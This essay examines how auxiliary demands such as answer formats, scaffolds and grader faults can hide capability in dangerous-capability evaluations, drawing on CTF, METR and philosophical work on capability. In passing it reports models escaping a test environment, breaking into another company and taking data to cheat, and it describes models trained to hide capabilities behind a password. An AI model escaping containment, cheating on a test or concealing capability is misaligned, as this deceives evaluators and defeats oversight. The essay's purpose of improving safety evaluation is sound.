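# How Auxiliary Task Demands Hide Capability in Dangerous-Capability Evaluations

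## What dangerous-capability evaluations test, and how a failed test is used

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable serious harm, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to make a biological weapon. AI developers, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and independent groups run these tests before a model's release. The results help decide which safeguards the model needs, and a low score is a common argument for lighter ones. A model can score low because it lacks the ability or because of something incidental, such as an unclear answer format, a missing tool or a short time limit.

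A small example comes from a type of hacking contest called capture-the-flag (CTF). The organisers hide a short string, the flag, in a program, website or file, and competitors submit the string to prove they have solved the puzzle. One puzzle from the 2019 ångstromCTF contest, Blank Paper, is a damaged PDF file. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes a language model's attempt at it. The model inspected the raw bytes and saw that null bytes had replaced the four characters that open every PDF. It wrote a script to restore them, extracted the text of the repaired file and found the flag, but the checker rejected it. The puzzle's description didn't specify the wrapper that should go around the string, so the model tried flag{...} and actf{...}, and the checker rejected both. The researchers then looked up a competitor's write-up, which confirmed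 that the model had the right answer.

They found four faulty puzzles like this among the 658 in CTF-Dojo. They noticed the faults only because the models kept resubmitting the same string, so there may be others. CTF-Dojo is for training models, and no safety decision depended on it, but similar faults turn up in test sets. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) had to correct the flag format of one task in InterCode-CTF, a benchmark that Google DeepMind had also used. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) found unclear answer formats in CVE-Bench, a test of whether models can exploit known security holes.

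### Models, agents and graders

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. Developers can change what a model does by rewording the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged, or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

A model cannot repair a PDF without a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government testing institutes, described the loop they used to test OpenAI's o1 model before its release. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. It then converts the model's reply into a command, runs it on an isolated virtual computer, adds the output to the record and sends the model the updated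 prompt. In the American cyber tests, the loop continued until the model submitted the right flag or had produced 100 messages.

Any part of that loop can fail for reasons unrelated to hacking. The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but still warned that their results might understate what the model could do, partly because they had spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost.

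Finally, a grader turns the submission into a score. Graders are usually software that looks for an exact or approximate match, automatic tests of submitted code, or other language models acting as judges (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*). The score also depends on how attempts are counted. When US AISI gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 CTF tasks, the model solved 45% of the tasks at least once, but its average success rate per attempt was 35%.

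### The main kinds of test

Carter Musheno's primer for the Washington think tank CSIS, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), proposes calling a capability dangerous only if it substantially lowers some obstacle on a plausible route to harm, such as the expertise, time or number of people an attack needs. Most testing concentrates on cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, autonomy, and AI research.

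Cyber tests are mostly agent tasks, since an agent can attack a real program on a virtual machine without hurting anyone. In September 2026, Anthropic reported results on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Test environments do not always contain the models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their test environment, broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and taken information that helped them cheat on the test. Evaluators therefore don't need a test to show that the strongest models can hack at all. Low scores still matter for the hardest tasks, for smaller models, and for any claim that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one.

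Biology is harder to test directly, because no responsible tester will let a model try to make a pathogen, so testers use substitutes. The easiest to run is a set of multiple-choice questions, such as the LAB-Bench questions on biology research that US AISI gave to o1. Open-answer questions are closer to real use because the model has to produce the answer rather than pick it, but someone then has to judge it. Specialists can also question the model at length, which is called expert red teaming. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, alongside automated tests and two uplift trials.

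An uplift trial measures how much an AI system helps human users with a task, compared with people who do not have it (Song, Xue and colleagues, *The Singapore Consensus*, 2025). CSIS cites one in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Because this figure compares odds rather than probabilities, a 20% success rate in the internet group, for example, would correspond to about 54% in the other group. A separate trial with 153 people in a real laboratory found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether participants completed a multistage procedure. That result could mean that the models had little to offer, that participants asked them the wrong things, or that the work needed hands-on skill that text could not supply.

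Autonomy tests measure how much an agent can get done on a computer without human help. METR, a nonprofit that specialises in these tests, published an example protocol in 2024 that ranks tasks by how long they would take a human. The easiest are questions that take a few minutes. A task of one to four hours might involve building a phishing site with a plausible domain and login page. The top level, 64 hours or more, requires the agent to find a vulnerability in a network, write a worm to exploit it and turn the network into a botnet. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview also included task-based autonomy tests.

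METR thought that AI systems doing AI research by themselves might be an even greater concern, since they could speed up everything else. Tests in this area resemble routine research tasks. In CORE-Bench, which Mohl and colleagues ran with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent receives the code behind a published paper and must get it working, then answer questions about the results. For one question about the colour of a line in a graph, the grader accepts "blue" but rejects "light blue" and the numerical code for a matching colour.

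### From a score to a safeguard

Company policies and some laws require developers to act on results like these. Under METR's protocol, for example, evaluators run the tasks, combine the results into a single score, and adjust that score for whatever better prompting, tools or further training might add. They compare the adjusted score with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. Then they decide which safeguards are needed for the next step, which could be using the model in-house, releasing it, or building a larger one.

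METR's scoring method shows how much a fault in a test can matter. METR groups its tasks into levels, where level L holds tasks that take a human between 4^L and 4^(L+1) minutes. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level, adds the averages, raises 4 to that total, and divides by 60 to get a "horizon" in hours. In one of METR's hypothetical examples, an agent succeeds at every task on level 0, 94% on level 1, 80% on level 2, 50% on level 3 and 10% on level 4. The total is 3.34, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours. As a very conservative bound, METR was willing to say that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, meaning a risk above 0.1%.

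Suppose the grader wrongly rejects all of this agent's correct answers on level 3. The total falls to 2.84 and the horizon to about 51 minutes. The agent is as capable as before, but its measured horizon is now in the range that METR considered safe. A fault that affects a whole level is large, and METR tells evaluators to read the transcripts of failed runs to catch such faults. But small faults matter too, because the formula is exponential and each 0.1 lost from the total shortens the horizon by about 13%.

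METR recommends repeating the tests until the statistical uncertainty lies clear of the threshold, which is a good way to deal with luck. But more runs do not help when a grader rejects the right answer every time, because the error bars only shrink around the wrong number. Similarly, US AISI and UK AISI noted in their report that their error bars did not cover how the results might change with a different agent design.

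In June 2026, Anthropic judged a new model powerful enough to release in two configurations. The public one, Claude Fable 5, had extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity. Only a small number of trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, which lacked those safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards, writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that when a request sets off the filters, the user is switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

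Claude Opus 5 came a month later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model opens its risk findings by stating that Opus 5 was "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. There is no sign that this comparison was wrong, but it shows how an unremarkable score becomes a reassurance. If the tests had understated Opus 5's capability, Fable 5's risk assessment would have been applied to a model it did not fit.

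According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the risk chapter in the Mythos Preview card, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Crossing a threshold, as in the METR example, should therefore have less abrupt consequences. The overall assessment still relies partly on low scores, however. Song and colleagues, summarising the views of a 2025 conference with more than 100 participants, wrote that current tests were "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

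### Why a low score needs more suspicion here

On an ordinary benchmark, a score that is too low is mainly a problem for the company selling the model. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent plays a customer-service worker, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of them. When they excluded those tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Developers whose models lose points this way have good reason to find the errors and complain.

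With dangerous capabilities, by contrast, developers often have an incentive to accept a low score, because it means a quicker release and fewer annoyed users. Finding a fault in the grader could take those benefits away. Even developers acting in good faith can be affected, since people check unwelcome results more carefully than convenient ones. A high cyber score is also good advertising, so the incentive is not uniform. Customers soon complain if a test overstates a model's ability and the developer adds safeguards it didn't need. But when a test understates the ability, a necessary safeguard is missing, and the first person to find out may be someone who wants to misuse the model.

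A pass rate does not show why a model failed. It records performance (what the model did on the test), but the safety decision depends on competence (what the model can do under fair conditions). *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) describes UK AISI's review of 6,390 records of agents attempting security tasks. In about 30% of its attempts, one model had not tried to solve the task. It had entered refusals, mostly variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", into the tool for submitting flags, and the grader had marked them as wrong answers. UK AISI concluded that it could not comment on whether the model could solve those tasks.

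Other cases are harder to classify. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) covers 18 runs by GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, of which 7 failed. In four of the failures, the model seems to have worked out the component values correctly but ended the session before writing them into the required file. The researchers had only summary records, so they inferred this cause. A hospital that had commissioned the audit could reasonably count those four runs as failures because it received no audit, while someone testing whether the model can assess the security of a clinical system could reasonably give it credit for them.

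## What it means for a model to have a capability

Whether GPT-4o deserves credit for the four audits it never wrote down depends on what "capability" means. Linguists have a similar problem. In 1965, Noam Chomsky separated competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they say and understand on a particular occasion. A fluent English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday" and still know that the past tense is "swam". The same speaker may get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses because it exceeds their working memory. Someone who has never learned Mandarin also fails to understand a Mandarin sentence, but because they don't know the language.

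### Competence and performance in machines

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied Chomsky's distinction to image-recognition systems. Researchers often took a machine's strange errors as evidence that it worked nothing like a human mind. Firestone pointed out that his fellow psychologists wouldn't accept this inference about an infant or a chimpanzee without first checking whether the test also required something the subject couldn't do.

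One of the strange errors involved patterns of visual noise. Where people saw only bars and swirls, image classifiers confidently labelled one pattern a crossword puzzle. But the classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels, with no option for something that only resembled a crossword puzzle. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same kind of list, their answers agreed with the classifiers' more often than chance would predict, so at least part of the original difference came from restricting the classifiers to fixed labels.

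This kind of check can also confirm that a model lacks an ability. Another group trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. Firestone looked for an explanation other than inability and found none. The pictures were simple, and people and machines chose between the same two answers. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. Those networks are now old, but a failure is still better evidence of inability once the tester has ruled out other explanations.

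Firestone calls cases like the crossword one "competence without performance". The reverse, performance without competence, is just as common. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using crude rules such as answering yes whenever the two sentences shared enough words. Its score dropped when researchers wrote examples where those rules failed. Safety testers worry more about scores that are too low, but they need a definition of capability that handles both errors, because otherwise they could "correct" any low score by helping the model until it passed.

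Language models can show competence without performance in a way that people can't. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model, which hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions. Such a model may be unable to answer a psychology question in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

Some researchers use "capability" to mean observable performance, while others mean a property behind the score. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines it as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, which has the advantage that anyone can observe it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats a capability as a hidden property of the system that predicts success when combined with the demands of a particular task. For safety purposes, the hidden property is what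 matters, since people who misuse a model will not follow the evaluator's protocol. A score is then only evidence, and whoever interprets it has to say what it is evidence of. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that anyone who reads a score as a capability already relies on a theory of capability, usually without stating it.

### Harding and Sharadin's definition

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) give the most detailed theory of this kind for language models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. A tester shows him some vases and compares his verdicts with the truth. Each vase is a query, and the lighting, the time allowed and whether Kevin may touch the glaze are background conditions.

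Suppose a tester wants to know whether a language model can add two-digit numbers. Each query is a pair such as (23, 34), and the model succeeds if its output matches the sum. The model can't take a bare pair of numbers as input, so the tester needs a prompting strategy, a rule that turns queries into text, such as inserting the numbers into "What is x + y?". Harding and Sharadin count the prompting strategy as a background condition, along with content filters, hidden instructions and the settings that control how a program picks words from the model's probabilities. The model itself is only the trained network, which takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that could come next.

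A deliberately naive protocol tests for an ability with one query under one set of conditions. The tester concludes that the model has the ability if the model succeeds and lacks it if the model fails.

A model can give a correct answer by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random. Eventually it will answer 57 when someone asks for 23 + 34. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it will produce any particular 20-token answer about once in 10^100 attempts. UNIFORM clearly can't do everything, so a tester needs many queries and should look for reliable success. But more queries don't help if the test conditions are bad, since Kevin may be an excellent judge of vases and still fail with every vase in a dark room.

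The natural fix is to say that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox analysis and think that most machine-learning practitioners have something like it in mind. It handles both UNIFORM and the dark room, but they object that it is too generous, because a model can get the right answer while doing something other than X.

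A model that replies 57 to the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" has followed an instruction to print a number, which is not addition. Requiring reliability rules out this fixed prompt, because it would fail for 24 + 34. But the requirement doesn't rule out a prompting strategy that works out each sum and inserts it into the instruction, since a strategy can be any rule for turning queries into text. With that strategy, the model succeeds on every pair of numbers, so the orthodox analysis implies that a model that can only copy can add.

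Harding and Sharadin's solution adapts an old idea from debates about free will. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) traces one version to G. E. Moore, who proposed in 1912 that people can do something if they would do it when they chose to. Later philosophers replaced choosing with trying. In Harding and Sharadin's version, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across queries when it "tries" to.

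The quotation marks are theirs, and they don't assume that models have intentions. An output counts as an attempt at X if the best explanation for it is that it was directed at X. They judge an explanation by how well it predicts what would have happened if the input had been different. This leads to a behavioural test in which the output should change when the tester changes something that matters to X and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't.

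Suppose a model answers 57 to the question "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, and rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. A model instructed to output 57 fails the first check, because it still answers 57 when asked for 24 + 34. The tester has to edit the question and leave the instruction alone, because if the prompting strategy recalculates the number in the instruction to match the new question, copying will look just like adding.

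In Harding and Sharadin's other example, the model outputs 57 in response to a prompt for a random number between 50 and 60. This should fail the second check, since a trivial rewording ought to produce a different number. One rewording isn't enough, because a model that picks evenly among the eleven numbers will repeat 57 one time in eleven, and will pass one check of each kind about 8% of the time. With three rewordings, the chance that it repeats 57 every time falls to one in 1,331.

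A model can also try and fail. If it answered 56 to the original question, 57 when 23 was changed to 24, and 56 again when the original question was reworded, it would count as attempting addition and getting it wrong.

The full protocol has five steps:

1. Decide what will count as doing X, and write many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
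3. Turn each query into a prompt and record the model's output.
4. Apply a test for trying, chosen in advance, and throw away the outputs that were not attempts.
5. If there is a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries, conclude that it can do X. If there is none, conclude that it can't.

The negative conclusion in step 5 is shakier than the positive one, because the tester has tried only some of the possible conditions.

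Step 4 would have changed the result in the UK AISI review, where one model had submitted refusals as answers. A refusal doesn't count as an attempt because it stays the same when the tester swaps in a different task. Suppose a model faces 100 tasks, refuses 30, solves 35 and fails the other 35. Its raw score is 35%, but it solved 50% of the tasks it attempted. It wouldn't necessarily have solved half of the tasks it refused, since those may have been the ones that looked most dangerous, and possibly the hardest. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of queries.

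The behavioural test suits arithmetic better than most dangerous capabilities. In translation, for example, it is hard to find a change to the input that shouldn't affect the output. Harding and Sharadin accept that testers may sometimes have to look inside the network, and they leave open what test would suit larger systems built around language models. In a CTF challenge, a tester could plant a different flag and check that the agent submits the new one, then rewrite the background story and check that it still submits the right one. That would catch an agent that had memorised the flag, but would do little to distinguish a poor attempt at hacking from aimless commands.

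Other work, including *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), has adopted the definition. The definition is useful for safety testing mainly because it requires testers to separate three questions that a pass rate combines: whether the model attempted the task, whether it succeeded when it tried, and whether the result would have been different under other conditions.

### Masked abilities

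A glass packed in bubble wrap will probably survive a fall, but it is still fragile. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), it seems that an object can have a disposition regardless of what it does, so a glass that never breaks may be as fragile as one that does. The bubble wrap *masks* the fragility. *Unfinkable dispositions* notes that Mark Johnston discussed such cases as masking in 1992.

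*On Dispositional Masks* points out that wrapping around a glass masks its fragility even if nobody ever drops the glass. It also distinguishes using a word like "fragile" to explain why something broke from using it to predict what would break. This distinction helps in interpreting a failed capability test. A score of zero is a good predictor of how the model will do on the same test again, but it may be a very poor predictor of how the model will do once someone fixes the answer format.

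In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, a model looks incapable, but the researchers know it has the capability because they trained it to behave this way. They then used these models to compare methods for bringing out hidden capabilities.

Masking a disposition keeps it from showing without removing it. *Finkish Dispositions* gives the example of glass-blowers, who can anneal a new joint to make it less fragile. Packing the glass protects it but leaves it as fragile as before. Harding and Sharadin apply the idea of masking to a content filter that catches every harmful output. The model and filter together can't produce the harmful material, but the model on its own still can. Like packing, the filter protects only while it is in place, so anyone who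 steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) gets the model without that protection.

Training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests is harder to classify. It changes the network itself, as annealing changes the glass. Harding and Sharadin think it mostly affects how often the model tries, not how often it succeeds when it does try. Their reasons are that this training changes the network relatively little, that cleverly worded prompts get around it, and that a small amount of further training undoes it.

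If refusal training worked perfectly, no prompt could ever make the model try. This possibility raises a version of the best-known objection to defining ability by trying. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would succeed if he tried to take one from the bowl, but he can't bring himself to try. The definition implies that he can take a red sweet, but most people would say that he can't. Harding and Sharadin admit that the case is a problem for their account. They suggest borrowing an amendment that Mandelkern and colleagues developed for human abilities, which requires that some action actually available to the model would lead to success. Kittle argues that this amendment doesn't escape Lehrer's objection.

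Whether safety testers should treat a model that won't attempt a dangerous task as capable of it depends on how much control outsiders have over the model. If outsiders can only send it prompts, and no prompt makes it try, they can't get the dangerous output, and it hardly matters whether the model has the capability in a philosophical sense. If they can download and retrain the model, they may remove its aversion to the task, so testers would learn little about the risk by testing the model while it still refuses.

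### When the prompt supplies the ability

A tester who tries to reveal a model's hidden ability always risks supplying something the model didn't have. The copied sum is an extreme case, and real prompts are harder to judge.

In Blank Paper, the damaged-PDF task from the previous section, telling the model how to wrap the flag would remove an obstacle unrelated to repairing files. Telling it that the first four characters were missing, and what they were, would solve half the puzzle for it. The model would still have to write a script and extract the text, so success would demonstrate those skills but not the ability to diagnose the damage. Evaluators can guard against giving away answers by writing one prompt for all the tasks, covering the tools and the answer format, before they look at any solutions.

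Harding and Sharadin draw a similar distinction between two common techniques. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt helps get the model to attempt the right task, among other things. Asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. Neither technique gives the model the answer to the question it is being tested on.

The same issue arises when testers fine-tune a model. If it fails before the extra training and passes afterwards, the training may have brought out an ability or taught a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the difference in bits. Before the model trains on each example, they calculate how many bits it would take to encode the right answer using the model's current predictions. An answer to which the model gives a probability of one half costs one bit, and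 less likely answers cost more. They subtract the average cost that remains on new examples after training, then add up the differences:

EDL = Σ (cost of example *i* before training on it − average cost after training)

Two models might both score zero before training and reach zero loss after it. One already has the ability and needs only to learn which task it faces. Its loss is 6 bits on the first right answer, 2 bits on the second and zero on the rest, for a total of 8 bits. The other has to learn the skill from scratch. Its loss is 6 bits per answer for 1,000 examples, then falls steadily to zero over the next 1,000, for a total of about 9,000 bits. The two models have identical scores before and after training, but the second had to learn far more from the training data.

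Donoway and colleagues report that their experiments on models with up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) are consistent with this account. When they taught a model a skill such as multiplication in advance, the information it needed later fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. They also warn that a model learns a format quickly, which can cause rapid early improvement unrelated to the capability, so they recommend scoring only the answer.

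*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 400 bytes, about as much as a few sentences of text. A complicated skill is unlikely to fit into that space, so most of what the model needed must already have been there. However, there is no sharp line between bringing out a capability and teaching one, and the number of bits also depends on the training method. I would therefore trust a very small or very large number of bits more than one in the middle.

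Memorisation is another way to succeed without the ability in question. If Kevin has seen every vase before and remembers the labels, his perfect score shows only that he recognises those vases. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect. The usual remedy is to test on new questions. Harding and Sharadin add that Kevin could still earn a living at an auction house that sold only the vases he knew, because he has a narrower ability that is good enough for that job, even though he lacks the general one.

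### Where the model ends and the scaffold begins

An agent's success is partly due to its scaffold. A program that tries random four-digit codes can eventually open a lock, but its success isn't due to the random-number generator, since counting up from 0000 would work just as well. Similarly, a scaffold might run a security scanner, test every suspected weakness and use a language model only to write the report. One way to check is to put a much weaker model in the same scaffold. If the success rate hardly changes, the success is mainly due to the scaffold.

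Harding and Sharadin think the boundary between a model and its background conditions is largely a matter of convention. By their rule, testers may as well treat a feature as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation, and as a background condition if they vary it. When a scaffold becomes very elaborate, for instance by chaining many calls to a language model in complicated ways, Harding and Sharadin would call the result a new model.

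*Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) draws on Harding and Sharadin's account and describes a related problem in robotics. Tests of a single drone reveal little about what a swarm can do, but treating every collection of machines as one agent can hide important differences between them. The paper recommends that evaluators not assume in advance which scale is right.

Stating which system a claim covers matters more than the choice of label. "This model can't find the vulnerability" is a much larger claim than "this model can't find it in our scaffold". If customers can use the model only through a finished product with a fixed scaffold, testing that product may be enough to learn what they can do with it. If they can connect the model to their own software, the evaluator has tested only one of the many scaffolds they might build.

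### When the capability is dangerous

Harding and Sharadin require reliable success, but they note that for some harmful capabilities a single success may be cause for concern. An attacker might find a model very useful even if it worked only one time in a hundred, though a customer wouldn't pay for a coding assistant that unreliable. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of producing a working exploit, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one.

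How much a low success rate matters depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success. A program can run 300 candidate exploits and see which one works. Someone with 300 candidate protocols for making a pathogen would have to try them in a laboratory, which takes time, money and materials. Evaluators should therefore worry at a lower success rate in cybersecurity than in biology, at least for tasks that a computer can check. Even for those tasks the threshold is above zero, because some chances are too small to be useful. UNIFORM has some chance of printing a working exploit, but nobody could make the 10^100 attempts needed to get one.

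Memorisation also matters differently when the capability is dangerous. A model that recites a working toxin recipe from its training data has not shown that it understands chemistry, so a test of chemical reasoning should give it no credit. But a person who wants the recipe can use it whether or not the model understands it, so a test of whether the model can supply the recipe should count the same output as a success. The evaluator therefore has to decide which of these abilities the test is meant to measure.

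Finally, the model rarely has to do everything itself. Harding and Sharadin separate the claim that a model can create malware from the claim that inexperienced programmers can create malware using the model. The second claim may be true even if the first is false, though they left its analysis for another paper. The prompt with half the solution is an unfair test of what the model can do alone, but it may be exactly the right test of what the model can do for someone who already knows that half. Uplift trials directly measure what people can do with the model, but only for the people who take part and in the time they have.

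Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* similarly argues that evaluators who want to put a limit on what people could get out of a model have to compare their own labour and skills with those of the people they are worried about. If two evaluators spend a week failing to get an exploit from a model, that is some evidence about what a teenager could do with it in a weekend, but much weaker evidence about what a team of professional hackers could do in six months.

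## What makes a demand auxiliary

The model that repaired Blank Paper, the damaged PDF, failed because it couldn't guess how to wrap the flag. Guessing the wrapper was an auxiliary task demand. An auxiliary task demand is a test requirement that can cause failure by itself but is not part of the construct, the ability the tester wants to measure.

The idea comes from developmental psychology. Young children often fail a task because they misunderstand the question, have to remember too many things at once or can't hold back a response. Hu and Frank (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They note that psychologists define task demands only informally, in much the same way as above.

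### Demands and difficulty

Hu and Frank use an arithmetic test to distinguish demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, so a child who can work out 47 + 38 but not 4,718 + 3,892 has reached a limit in arithmetic. Turning the sums into word problems changes the demands of the test, even if the sums stay the same. If the same child gets lost in a story about 47 marbles and 38 more, the cause may just be poor reading. The story could also help a child who finds marbles more familiar than plus signs, so a change in demands can raise or lower the score.

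Hu and Frank describe a test with fewer demands as purer, not more lenient. On a maths test, accepting any answer within ten of the right one will raise the marks of pupils who can't add, whereas reading the word problems aloud will mostly help pupils who can add but struggle to read. Evaluators can check a change to a test by trying it on a model that they know lacks the ability. If that model's score rises, the test has probably become more lenient.

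Some changes lower an auxiliary demand but also raise the score of a model that lacks the capability. In a multiple-choice test, the model doesn't have to produce the answer, which Hu and Frank count as a lower demand. But with four options, a model that knows nothing will score about 25% by guessing, so the evaluator has to compare the result with chance.

### Three kinds of auxiliary factor

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) say that an auxiliary demand must lower performance and be conceptually independent of the construct being measured. Larger numbers in an arithmetic test lower performance, but they aren't an auxiliary demand because handling them is part of arithmetic ability. An unusual font has nothing to do with arithmetic, but it isn't an auxiliary demand either if everyone can still read it, because it doesn't lower performance.

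A grammar test can include an auxiliary demand. The tester can show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask it to reply 1 or 2, depending on which is better English. Or the tester can skip the question and compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. Models often do better when the tester compares probabilities, so answering the question adds difficulty. This demand is auxiliary because a speaker can follow the rules of grammar without being able to answer questions about them.

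Millière and Rathkopf count task demands as one of three kinds of auxiliary factor. Another is a limit on how much computation the model can do before it answers. Such a limit restricts the resources for the main task rather than adding a second one, as when a student has to do a calculation without pen and paper. The two demonstrated this with an experimental model in which the tester can set how many times an internal processing step repeats. The model had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because the ___ were too big. With few repetitions it preferred "jars", and with more it preferred "glow sticks", though the network and the question were the same. This one example doesn't show how common the effect is, but it shows why a wrong answer under a tight limit is weak evidence of inability.

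The remaining kind is interference inside the network, where the model has learned a way to solve the problem but another process disrupts it. The clearest case comes from small networks that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 is 2). Some had developed a general method but also retained memorised answers from training, which interfered with their results on new sums until further training removed them.

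The evidence from language models is weaker. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models did little better than guessing. However, simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity usually recovered the right count with more than 80% accuracy, and the models' last layers lowered the right answer's probability. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models encode the answer and then suppress it.

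There are two reasons to doubt that the models could count letters. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each letter, so the classifiers may have done some of the counting themselves. They also measured the suppression only on questions the models got wrong, where something in the network was bound to favour a wrong answer. The models may have had the information about letters but no working way to turn it into a count, in which case they couldn't count letters in any useful sense.

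### The letter-string dispute

Conceptual independence is the harder of the two conditions to apply, as a long argument about letter puzzles shows. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised these puzzles to study analogy while requiring as little background knowledge as possible. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of letter puzzle. They concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

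But GPT-3 had seen the alphabet many times in training. In *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested it with a made-up alphabet and steps of two letters instead of one, and it did much worse than people on nearly every type of puzzle. Wu and colleagues gave the reasoning behind such tests in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They argued that a general method should work about as well when the tester changes the usual conditions, while a method tied to those conditions should do worse.

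In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a more systematic version. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet above each puzzle. If b and u trade places, for example, a u c d changes to a u c e. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet and averaged 75%. The GPT models did worse with the altered alphabets, especially the symbols, and GPT-4 averaged 45% overall.

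Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new alphabets had added an auxiliary demand. They argued that to solve the puzzles, a model has to convert letters into positions in an unfamiliar list, which requires counting, and language models are bad at counting. They gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code, without telling it what to use the code for. It mostly used the code to look up positions, and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from people's. Without code, it did significantly worse. On one type of puzzle it got only one out of ten right, and that was the only one where it had used code to measure the gap between letters.

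Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the puzzles require counting, because a solver can see which letter follows b without knowing that b is sixth in the list. They had also asked GPT-4 which letter came before or after another in the altered alphabets, and it was right 97% to 100% of the time. If a puzzle needed five such look-ups and each succeeded 97% of the time, GPT-4 would get all five right in about 86% of puzzles, far more than it solved. This assumes that a look-up is as easy in the middle of a puzzle as it is alone, which may not hold because GPT-4 had to do all the steps of a puzzle without writing any of them down.

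The experiment by Webb and colleagues has a similar problem. They told the version of GPT-4 without code to give only its answer, while the version with code could write out its reasoning at length, and usually did. The improvement could therefore have come from better counting or from more room to think. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, the obstacle could have been a task demand or a limit on computation. Results also varied a lot between types of puzzle. GPT-4 with code solved 70 of 120 puzzles overall but none of the 20 that required repairing a faulty sequence, though in 16 of those its answer followed a different rule that also fitted the example.

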